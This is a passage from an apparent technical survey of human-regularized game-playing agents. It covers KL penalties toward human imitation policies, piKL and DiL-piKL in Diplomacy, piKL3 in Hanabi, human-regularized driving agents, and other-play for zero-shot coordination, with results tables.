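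In the corridor, an agent that always steps left never does something that people do 30% of the time. KL(π‖τ) is only 0.36 for this agent, but KL(τ‖π) is infinite. Now suppose that nobody in the recordings ever stopped to wait, and that the agent waits 1% of the time and otherwise copies people exactly. KL(π‖τ) is infinite, but KL(τ‖π) is only 0.01. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that, for language models, KL(π‖τ) discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy, while KL(τ‖π) penalizes giving too little probability to outputs that the reference supports.

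The choice also changes the best policy. With KL(τ‖π), it becomes λτ(*a*)/[α − *Q*(*a*)], where α is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-action example at λ = 0.2, this gives about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.88, compared with 0.001, 0.03 and 0.97 under the piKL objective. The first action, which is the most common among humans, is therefore chosen about 7% of the time instead of about 0.1%.

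The piKL direction might suit an agent that needs to act sensibly, because it lets the agent abandon a common human mistake. A model that predicts what other people will do has more reason to retain all their habits. In practice, the strength of the penalty seems to matter more than its direction. Jacob and colleagues used both directions and did not find the exact form critical. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains a chess policy with a penalty of this kind, cites a finding that the range of actions a policy retains depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the scale of the rewards. The paper sets the strength by experiment.

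### Tree search with a human prior

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues did not have to add a penalty, because a standard planning method already contains one. Monte Carlo tree search, which the self-play program AlphaZero made famous, explores possible continuations from the current position. At each position along the way, it tries the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* τ(*a*) √*N* / [1 + *n*(*a*)].

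Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result of move *a* so far, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries at that position. The second term is a bonus, scaled by the constant *c*, for moves that have high probability under the prior policy τ and that the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, a neural network estimates who is winning, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. At the end, the program chooses a move with probability proportional to the number of times the search tried it.

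Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these proportions approximately maximize

Σ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − λ KL(τ‖π), with λ = *c*√*N* / (*k* + *N*),

where *k* is the number of legal moves. The link is the bonus. If π(*a*) rises slightly, the penalty term improves at the rate λτ(*a*)/π(*a*). Counting one extra try for each move, π(*a*) is [1 + *n*(*a*)]/(*k* + *N*), and substituting this gives exactly the bonus in the search formula. Each new try therefore goes to the move that would raise the penalized objective fastest.

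The minus sign before the KL term is essential because a plus sign, which appears in Jacob and colleagues' paper, would reward the search for departing from the prior. λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so a longer search relies less on the prior, although the paper's main text incorrectly describes λ as growing with √*N*.

AlphaZero learns its prior from self-play. If the prior is learned from human play instead, the same search penalizes departures from human play, and *c* sets the size of the penalty. Jacob and colleagues used Maia for chess and, for Go, trained their own policy on about 73,000 professional games. They limited the search to 50 tries per move, far fewer than a strong program would use. The table gives the share of human moves predicted correctly and the search's win rate in 1,000 games against the same policy without search, counting draws as half a win.

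| Setting | Chess moves predicted (players rated 1900–1999) | Chess win rate | Go moves predicted (professionals) | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| *c* = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| *c* = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| *c* = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| *c* = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| *c* = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

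The gains in prediction are small, at most 1.1 percentage points in chess and 0.7 in Go, but well above the standard error of about 0.1. They matter mainly because search made play much stronger without making it less human-like until the penalty became quite weak. At *c* = 1, the search won more than 90% of its games and still predicted people better than the imitation policy did. Earlier researchers had found that search made Maia worse at predicting people, but they had used the settings of an ordinary chess engine.

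The gains fit the idea that search supplies missing planning. Search added only 0.2 points for players rated around 1100. For players around 1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, where people have more time to think.

An agent that beats the imitation policy may still be a poor match for people, and Jacob and colleagues did not test their chess and Go agents against human players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie in 7,483 online games against 2,412 players. Its search made an average of 50 tries per move, with more in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2528, compared with 2136 without search and 2318 when it searched equally in every position. The share of human moves that Allie predicted hardly changed,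 from 55.7% to 55.9%. Players still complained about blunders late in the game, though they knew that they were facing a program, which may have affected their impressions.

### piKL-hedge, for players who choose at the same time

This kind of tree search requires players to take turns and see the whole position. In Diplomacy, players give their orders simultaneously, so the value of an action depends on what the others choose, and their choices depend on what they expect everyone else to do. There is therefore no fixed *Q* to put into the formula.

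Jacob and colleagues deal with this by adapting hedge, an older algorithm in which simulated players choose repeatedly and gradually shift towards the actions that would have earned the most so far. Bakhtin and colleagues give the adapted version, piKL-hedge, in its clearest form. In round *t*, each player's policy is

π<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) ∝ exp{[*Q*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)] / (κ<sub>*t*−1</sub> + λ)},

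where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. *Q*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*a*) is the average reward that action *a* would have earned in the rounds so far, given what the others did. The temperature κ keeps the early rounds from reacting too strongly to a few results, and it shrinks towards zero. With λ = 0 this is ordinary hedge. Once κ is close to zero, the expression becomes τ(*a*) exp[*Q*(*a*)/λ], the best policy against fixed partners, except that *Q* now averages over partners who were adjusting too.

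On each turn in Diplomacy, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. The imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players. An action is a complete set of orders for a player's units.
2. The algorithm uses the formula to compute a policy over these actions for every player, and draws one action from each policy.
3. For each action a player could have taken, a neural network trained on human games estimates the resulting score if the other six had kept to the actions drawn. The algorithm updates the averages accordingly.
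4. After 512 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the algorithm averages each player's policies over all the rounds. The agent draws its real orders from its own average.

All seven simulated players have the same penalty, so the agent expects the others to pursue their own interests but in a recognisably human way. Bakhtin and colleagues later replaced the single λ with a range of values in a version called DiL-piKL.

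Jacob and colleagues proved a limit on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over all rounds, after penalties, by using the best single policy throughout. Total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average per round goes to zero whatever the other players do. It follows that the divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor ends up no higher than *D*/λ, where *D* is the range of possible rewards. This limit is loose. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000, while a policy that always took an action to which the anchor gave a one-in-a-million chance would have a divergence of about 14.

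Convergence to an equilibrium has been proved only for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the penalized game, and *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that a game with this kind of penalty has only one. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that the policies themselves also converge. Under the original rewards, a player could still gain by switching policy, but by at most λ log(1/τ<sub>min</sub>), where τ<sub>min</sub> is the anchor's lowest probability for any action. Researchers who only want strong play can remove this possible gain by shrinking λ over time or moving the anchor towards the current policy, as *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes. Doing so would also remove the pull towards human behaviour, which an agent needs if it has to work with people.

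The corridor shows why the guarantee doesn't extend to cooperative games. Suppose two copies of an agent practise together, each with an anchor that steps left 70% of the time. At λ = 0.5 the only equilibrium has each copy stepping left about 93% of the time. At λ = 0.2 there is a second equilibrium, in which each steps right about 98% of the time. The wrong convention is stable there because the weaker penalty for doing what most people don't is outweighed by the reward for matching the other copy. piKL-hedge would probably still settle on left, because its first rounds lean towards the anchor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

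### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL-hedge in no-press Diplomacy by playing one agent against six copies of the imitation policy. In a second test, they drew the players for each game at random from a pool of piKL-hedge and seven other programs, most of them from earlier research. Each game had seven players, so an equal share would be 14.3% in both tests.

| Penalty | Score against six imitation policies | Score in the mixed pool |
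|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| None (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the agent predicted the orders in 226 human games about as well as the imitation policy, and played better. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher than unpenalized search and predicted human orders roughly 6% more accurately. DORA, the agent trained entirely by self-play, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

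A penalty for departing from human behaviour can raise an agent's score in Diplomacy because progress depends on what the other players will support, and a plan that assumes human-like neighbours works better when the neighbours are human-like. In a two-player zero-sum game, departing from the best policy could only make the agent easier to exploit. The test against six imitation policies exaggerates the penalty's advantage because those opponents used the same policy that served as the agent's anchor. Carroll and colleagues had avoided this problem in Overcooked by fitting separate models for training and testing. In the mixed pool, where most opponents were different programs, the agent scored about 1 percentage point higher with the best penalty than with none, little more than the margin of error.

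The trade-off between predicting people and playing well was also sharper in Diplomacy than in chess and Go. No value of λ made the agent clearly better than imitation at predicting people, and the agent that matched imitation lost most of the available strength. In the mixed pool, the agent with λ = 0.1 scored less than half as much as an unpenalized search program that used the same networks.

### Results in Hanabi

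For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues combined the penalty with SPARTA, a search method for cooperative games. The agent guesses which cards it may be holding, simulates the rest of the game for each possible action, and averages the results to estimate *Q*. In the simulations, both players follow the imitation policy from the next turn on. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(*a*) exp[*Q*(*a*)/λ], the formula for fixed partners. The table shows how well the agent predicted people's actions. It also gives the agent's average score when playing with a copy of itself, both when the two drew actions at random from their policies and when they always took the most probable action.

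| Policy | Human moves predicted | Score, random draw | Score, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64% | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| λ = 10 | about 64% | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| λ = 2 | 62% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| λ = 1 | 60% | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Search without penalty | 25% | 20.2 | 20.0 |

At λ = 10, the score with randomly drawn actions rose by more than 6 points without worsening prediction. Taking the most probable action, without search, raised it by almost 11. Much of the penalized search's improvement therefore came from correcting the imitation policy's chance errors. Search still added 2.3 points to the score from taking the most probable action, and more at lower values of λ.

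Jacob and colleagues looked at the games and found that the penalized agents kept to human signalling conventions while avoiding many of the imitation policy's mistakes, especially those that ended the game with a score of zero. Such mistakes lose so many points that their *Q* values are far below those of better moves, so the agents avoid them even under a heavy penalty.

The penalty also helped the two agents cooperate with each other. Each agent searched as if its partner would follow the imitation policy, although the partner was searching too. Without a penalty, both moved far from that policy and scored lower than agents with a light penalty.

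None of these scores come from games with people. Unpenalized search scored about 20 points with a copy of itself but agreed with human players on only a quarter of their moves, which suggests that a person who read its hints by the usual conventions would often misunderstand them.

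## Human-regularized agents tested with people

Jacob and colleagues did not test their penalized agents with people. Later researchers tested human-regularized agents with people in Diplomacy and Hanabi. Researchers have tested the driving agents described at the end of this section only with recorded traffic and simulated drivers.

Zhang and colleagues built a chess program, Allie, whose strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 Elo points against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600. But chess is an easier test because a player doesn't need to share the opponent's conventions, so this result is weak evidence about cooperation.

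### A range of penalties instead of one

The original piKL method gives every simulated player the same penalty weight, λ. This doesn't describe seven real people very well, since some play by habit and others calculate carefully. Bakhtin and colleagues developed DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"), which replaces the single weight with a probability distribution over weights. In each round of planning, every simulated player draws a value of λ and uses it in the piKL formula to choose a policy, so some imitate people closely and others play almost entirely for points.

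In the Diplomacy experiments, the simulated players drew λ from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 with equal probability. The agent chose its real orders with λ = 0.0001, which is so low that the penalty hardly restricts it. On the first turn it used higher values, with λ = 0.01 for its real orders, so that its openings would be more varied and more like people's.

The range matters most for predicting serious mistakes. Suppose the anchor policy gives equal probability to two actions, but one of them would lose the player 0.1 of the total score. The formula, averaged over the four values of λ, predicts that players will make this mistake about 7% of the time, as does a single λ of 0.038. If the mistake loses 0.2 instead, the predicted rate falls to about 3% with the range and 0.5% with the single value. An agent using the range is therefore better prepared for people who occasionally make serious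 mistakes.

DiL-piKL also sets the agent's own λ separately from the λ values it assumes for others. Changing these two settings produces different kinds of agent, as in the example of the corridor where 70% of people step left.

| λ assumed for others | Agent's own λ | Kind of agent | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation | Steps left 70% of the time |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to imitation | Always steps left |
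| Zero | Zero | Equilibrium, with no pull towards human play | Always steps left or always steps right |
| A range from high to low | Low | DiL-piKL as used in Diplomacy | Most likely steps left nearly every time |

With one λ for everyone, piKL can only produce play somewhere between imitation and equilibrium. Separate values of λ let the agent expect human behaviour from others without copying all of it. This suits a game with strangers, who don't know what kind of player the agent is and so can't adjust to it in advance.

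### Self-play with a fixed human anchor

The agent plans only one turn ahead, so it needs a good estimate of how the rest of the game will go. Bakhtin and colleagues obtained one by putting DiL-piKL inside self-play training. On each turn of a practice game, training proceeds as follows:

1. A proposal network suggests likely orders for all seven players.
2. DiL-piKL computes a policy over those orders for each player, using an imitation policy as the anchor.
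3. A value network learns to predict the scores that follow from these policies, and the proposal network learns to suggest the orders they favour.

The two networks improve as training continues, but the anchor stays the same. The procedure closely follows DORA's but adds a pull towards human play to the planning algorithm. The value network therefore learns what a position is worth if strong but human-like players continue from it.

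Bakhtin and colleagues trained two such agents, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Both used the same settings when they later played against people.

Without the continuing penalty, an agent that started self-play from an imitation policy drifted from human play and scored 15% in a test among programs, compared with 29% for Diplodocus-Low and 28% for Diplodocus-High. Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training while still predicting human moves well.

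Penalized planning can also supply training data for other models. *DipLLM* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce the policies that piKL-hedge computes for no-press Diplomacy. The anchor is DipNet, an older imitation policy.

### The Diplomacy tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then organized a no-press tournament in which 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour to reduce the temptation to collude.

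The two Diplodocus agents, DORA, and BRBot played 50 games each. BRBot is an approximate best response to the imitation policy. It trained like Diplodocus, but with its own λ at zero and the other players' λ so high that they simply imitated people.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
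| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, and an equal share would be 14.3%. The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the starting country. The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one played only two games and the other played one.

The evidence that human data helped is fairly strong. Diplodocus-High led DORA by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 if the two results are independent. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly separate it from BRBot.

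They also point to their test among programs, where BRBot scored 18% and both Diplodocus agents scored at least 28%, with standard errors of about 1 point. However, five of the eight programs in the baseline pool used DiL-piKL themselves, so they probably behaved more like Diplodocus's training partners than people would.

An error in running the tournament adds some uncertainty to the results. To keep games short, each was supposed to have a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913. The contractor ended too many of the first 80 or so games between 1909 and 1911. The agents had trained on the intended odds, and the players had been told about them. Early endings may have helped players who gained centres quickly and hurt those planning for a longer game.

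The scores also don't measure how much the agents helped other players. The points in each game add up to 100%, so the six people playing with Diplodocus-High averaged about 12% each, which is normal for people losing to a strong player.

### What three experts thought of the agents

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review the tournament games without knowing which agent had played in them. Each expert saw seven games by each agent, one for every starting country, and no two experts saw the same game.

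All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", while another called it "very weak". Seven games per agent is a small sample, and the experts may have disagreed partly because they saw different games.

The three experts' comments describe the agents' cooperation in more detail than the scores do. DORA picked unnecessary fights and did not seem to expect people to retaliate. BRBot often supported other players' units, but two experts found much of this support random or senseless, and the third thought it signalled friendship to everyone at once, which made the signals meaningless. Diplodocus-High formed alliances well but kept pursuing its preferred ally after being refused. Diplodocus-Low signalled clearly but seemed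 to reconsider its alliances every turn.

In the answers about cooperation, a popular choice of ally isn't necessarily a good one. One expert wanted Diplodocus-Low as an ally partly because it seemed to change sides predictably enough to exploit. The same expert said DORA would be fun to have in a game because its presence would greatly improve their own chances of winning.

### Why a best response to imitation can overfit

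BRBot did well with people, as Carroll's human-aware agent did in Overcooked. But a best response to an imitation policy can also rely on that policy's flaws, as the agents in Deal or No Deal did.

Some of those flaws are ordinary mistakes. For example, an attack in Diplomacy might succeed only if the defender makes an error within ten turns. If the imitation policy errs on 10% of turns, the attack works 65% of the time in training, but only about 10% of the time against a competent person who errs on 1% of turns. The agent would start attacks that rarely succeed and might lose allies by doing so. Bakhtin and colleagues cite stalemate lines, defensive positions that hold only if the defender plays accurately, as a case where a value network's estimates should assume fewer blunders.

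Other flaws appear because the recordings don't cover what the agent tries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that an imitation policy has no well-defined reaction to a convention that the agent invents during training. Reinforcement learning may find an exploit that works only with that policy, such as an unusual action that happens to improve the policy's next move. A person who sees the same action may be confused, or decide that the agent is talking nonsense and quit.

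In Hanabi, the researchers' imitation policy averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself, and a plain best response to that policy averaged 23.19 points when paired with it. The researchers suspected that the best response had overfit to the policy because it scored so high with such a weak partner. But a skilled player would also raise a weak partner's score, so they needed to see how the agent did with people.

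### A three-step method for Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' alternative, piKL3, uses human regularization at three stages:

1. **A better model of people.** The researchers trained an imitation policy on about 235,000 two-player games. They then generated 250,000 new games in which each player searched for good actions under a penalty, with λ varying from player to player. A new imitation policy learned from these games. It could play at different strengths, averaging between 21.8 and 22.7 points with its own copy, depending on the λ it was told to follow.
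2. **A human-like best response.** An agent trained with this stronger model, choosing the action with the highest value of *Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with the original imitation policy as the anchor τ. With λ = 0.1, the agent prefers an action that people take 100 times less often only if it is worth at least 0.46 points more.
3. **Search during play.** The finished agent searches before each action, with a penalty for departing from the policy learned in step 2. Here λ is 2, so an action that this policy considers 100 times less likely needs to be worth 9.2 points more to become equally likely. Search therefore changes little unless the usual action looks disastrous, which can happen when a person does something unfamiliar.

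Step 3 uses a different anchor from step 2. It keeps the agent close to its own trained policy, which is only indirectly tied to human play.

### Hanabi with strangers and with experts

In the first human study, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people through social media, Hanabi communities and a board-game site. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, in random order and without first agreeing on conventions. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The platform hid everyone's identity, and the agents paused before acting so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were agents. A team that made three wrong plays scored zero.

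| People tested | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents averaged more points than the human experts did with the same group, but the overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so this lead is uncertain. Experts still did much better with each other, probably because they shared well-known conventions. The agents' training games came from a site that these experts seldom used.

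The study doesn't show that piKL3 was better than the plain best response. Over 56 games, piKL3 earned about 25 more points in total, and 20 of those came from games with the two newcomers. It did slightly worse with beginners and intermediate players.

Hu and colleagues ran a second study to see whether piKL3 had an advantage with experts, who are harder for an ordinary imitation policy to model. The experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

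This time piKL3 averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, compared with 21.21 over 111 games for the plain best response. Teams with piKL3 reached a perfect 25 in 31.9% of games, compared with 22.5% for teams with the other agent. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = .097 for the average score and p = .058 for perfect games). The experts could also learn the agents' habits over repeated games, so this study does not measure cooperation between strangers.

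Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately with people, so any advantage piKL3 has might come from the stronger human model, the penalty in training, the search during play, or a combination. In both Diplomacy and Hanabi, the tests with people favoured the more elaborate method over a plain best response, but not clearly enough to establish that it is better.

### When there is little or no human data

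Both projects had large collections of human games. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) studied Hanabi with far fewer. They used human-regularized self-play on 101,096 two-player games to build two "human proxies", which stand in for people as test partners. When paired with copies of themselves, the proxies scored 3 to 4 points more than the imitation policies they started from, and they still chose the same action as people 63% of the time.

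Researchers who enter the challenge receive only 1,858 two-player games. With this smaller collection, human-regularized self-play averaged 12.8 points with the proxies, compared with 2.1 for imitation alone and 10.2 for ordinary self-play. But a plain best response to an imitation policy scored 19.4, and off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored 21.0. With three players, human-regularized self-play scored higher than the best response, 14.0 to 11.9.

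One possible explanation is that an unreliable anchor pulls the agent towards mistakes as well as conventions. The test is limited because the proxies may share weaknesses that people don't have. Dizdarević and colleagues left games between the proxies and people to future work.

Describing the desired convention in words is another way to get an anchor without human games. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) gave a language model an instruction and a description of the current situation, and asked whether each possible action followed the instruction. They turned the answers into an anchor policy and used reinforcement learning to add the skill that the language model lacked.

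In a simple game, one player sees which of five balls are worth a point and calls out numbers to a blindfolded partner. Many codes would work, but instructing the agent to pick the ball whose number was called leads it to the code people would find natural. In Hanabi, different instructions produced equally strong agents with different styles. In tests, people coordinated significantly better when they knew the agent's instruction, which shows that it helps to tell people which convention an agent follows rather than expect them to work it out during the game.

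### Driving, tested with recorded traffic

Driving is a mixed-motive task that depends heavily on conventions. Drivers have their own destinations, but they all gain if they agree on who goes first. A reward for arriving safely doesn't specify which side of the road to use or how much space people expect.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained driving agents in a simulator built from real traffic scenes. They fitted an imitation policy τ to 30 minutes of human driving and penalized self-play agents for departing from it. The penalty, KL(τ‖π), discourages an agent's policy π from giving low probability to actions that are likely under τ.

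The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of themselves and then among cars that followed recorded human paths.

| Agent | Reached goal with copies | Collided with copies | Reached goal among recorded cars | Collided among recorded cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Human-regularized self-play | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |
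| Human-regularized training among recorded cars | 76.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 11.4% |

Ordinary self-play agents collided about three times as often when driving among recorded cars as when driving with copies of themselves. The penalty roughly halved their collision rate among recorded cars and helped more agents reach their goals. The human-regularized agents also avoided some faults of the imitation policy, which left the road about twice as often among recorded cars as they did. Agents trained among recorded cars collided less often there but also reached their goals less often.

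Later work changed the anchor and the amount of practice. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used as the anchor a large traffic model that was trained on human driving and took the whole scene as input. They wanted small, fast agents that could stand in for human drivers in tests of self-driving cars.

Besides the KL penalty, their agents receive a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the traffic model gives to each action. For a single decision with fixed values, the best policy under both terms is proportional to

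τ(*a*)<sup>1+α/β</sup> exp[*Q*(*a*)/β],

where α is the weight of the extra reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the weights are equal and both sides of the corridor are equally good, people's 70/30 split becomes about 84/16. The agent therefore favours common actions more strongly than people do, which could make simulated traffic less varied than real traffic.

Chang and colleagues' agents scored 0.741 for realism on a benchmark that compares simulated driving with recordings. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710 and the large traffic model scored 0.766, but Chang and colleagues' agents ran about ten times as fast as the large model. Their agents therefore resemble recorded drivers more closely than ordinary self-play agents do, but the benchmark does not test whether people would find them easier to drive with.

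In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data the anchor needs. Their agents practised for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The table shows the results in 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic.

| Human data used for the anchor | All collisions | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Reached goal without either |
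|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut the collisions that agents caused by two thirds, but the share of fully successful trips hardly changed, because more agents left the road. Ten minutes of data made the overall result worse.

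The remaining collisions were also milder. Of the collisions caused by agents trained without human data, 23.3% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. The share fell to 2.0% for a human-regularized agent. Human-regularized agents kept more distance, gave way more often and took about 6.4 seconds to reach their goals instead of 3.8. In the 200 most difficult scenes, they still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

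Agents trained directly among recorded cars caused even fewer collisions with them, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but did worse with copies of themselves. Agents may therefore do well with recordings partly because they have adapted to cars that never react. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents with simulated drivers that follow simple rules and can slow down for the car ahead, but these drivers capture only a small part of how people respond.

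Recorded cars can hit an agent from behind because they can't brake for it. They also can't hesitate, give way or take advantage of an agent that always yields, so these tests leave out much of what drivers do to coordinate. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that only real driving can fully test compatibility with people, and suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality as an intermediate step.

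## Other-play: avoiding arbitrary conventions without human data

In human-regularized training, agents learn people's conventions from recordings of human behaviour. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is for cases where no such recordings exist. It alters self-play so that an agent gains nothing from a convention that a stranger could only guess at. This gives the agent a reason to coordinate in a way that requires no guessing, even if the reward is slightly lower.

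### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves play and reward unchanged. In the corridor, swapping the names "left" and "right" for both walkers is a symmetry, because they still pass if they choose the same side and collide if they don't. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 relabellings, including the one that keeps every colour the same. The ranks have no such symmetry, because every stack must run from 1 to 5.

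Formally, a relabelling φ replaces each state, action and observation with another of the same kind, without merging any two. It is a symmetry if, for all states *s* and *s*′ and all actions *a*,

*P*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) and *R*(φ(*s*), φ(*a*), φ(*s*′)) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

where *P* is the probability that the players' actions lead from *s* to *s*′ and *R* is the reward. What each player observes must also stay the same apart from the labels. A policy π has a relabelled version φ(π), which behaves in the relabelled game exactly as π does in the original. If π always steps right, its relabelled version always steps left.

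Self-play looks for the policies π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> that maximize *J*(π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>), the average total reward when the two play together. Other-play instead maximizes

the average over φ of *J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>)),

with every symmetry φ equally likely. In the corridor, suppose both copies of an agent step right with probability *p*. Half the time the relabelling leaves the partner alone, and half the time it makes the partner step right with probability 1 − *p*. On average the partner steps right half the time, so the agent earns 0.5 whatever *p* is. Other-play can't solve the corridor, because nothing in the rules distinguishes one side from the other.

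At the start of every training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling, so cards that one Hanabi agent sees as red may appear blue to its partner. The partner can still learn from a hint which of its cards share a colour and which stack they belong to. But a code such as "red means discard your first card" stops working, because the partner receives the same hint as blue in one game and green in the next. Developers can add this step to any self-play algorithm if they can list the game's symmetries.

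### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1.0 in training. Another run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11. Under other-play, any reordering of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. If an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q*, its relabelled partner does so too, but spreads its remaining choices evenly over the other nine. The average reward is

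0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

This is 0.11 at *q* = 0, 0.9 at *q* = 1, and lower than 0.9 everywhere in between, so the best policy is to always pull the 0.9 lever, the one lever that self-play would never choose. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents did this both in training and when paired with agents from other runs.

Choosing the 0.9 lever yields a reward only if the partner reasons in a similar way. It yields nothing with a partner trained by ordinary self-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a best response to a mixture of self-play agents would choose among the nine better levers.

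### The optimality argument

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best method two developers could agree on if they must train their agents separately and share no labels. The argument has three steps:

1. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their reward. If both corridor walkers swap left and right, they pass or collide exactly as before.
2. Relabelling only the partner at random therefore gives the same average reward as relabelling each player independently at random. The other-play objective measures how a policy does when each side breaks the game's symmetries in its own way.
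3. Without shared labels, a training method has no means of preferring one relabelled version of a policy to another. Two agents trained separately will differ by a random relabelling, so their expected cross-play score is the other-play score of the policy they learned. No method can do better than the policy with the highest such score.

If one developer uses other-play, the other therefore cannot do better than to use it too. The argument assumes that the developers know all the symmetries and that every run finds the same solution apart from relabelling, but either assumption can fail.

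*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses the first by learning symmetries from experience of the game. It also widens the definition to include relabellings that leave a policy's expected reward unchanged even if they alter other details of play. Agents trained separately with these symmetries coordinated much better than agents trained with the original kind, although the result depends heavily on which policies the symmetries are learned from.

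### Hanabi with separately trained agents

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added other-play to an existing self-play algorithm, using the colour reorderings as the symmetries. They trained 12 agents by each method, three for each of four neural network designs. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether a card in their own hand was playable, discardable or neither for certain.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
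|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

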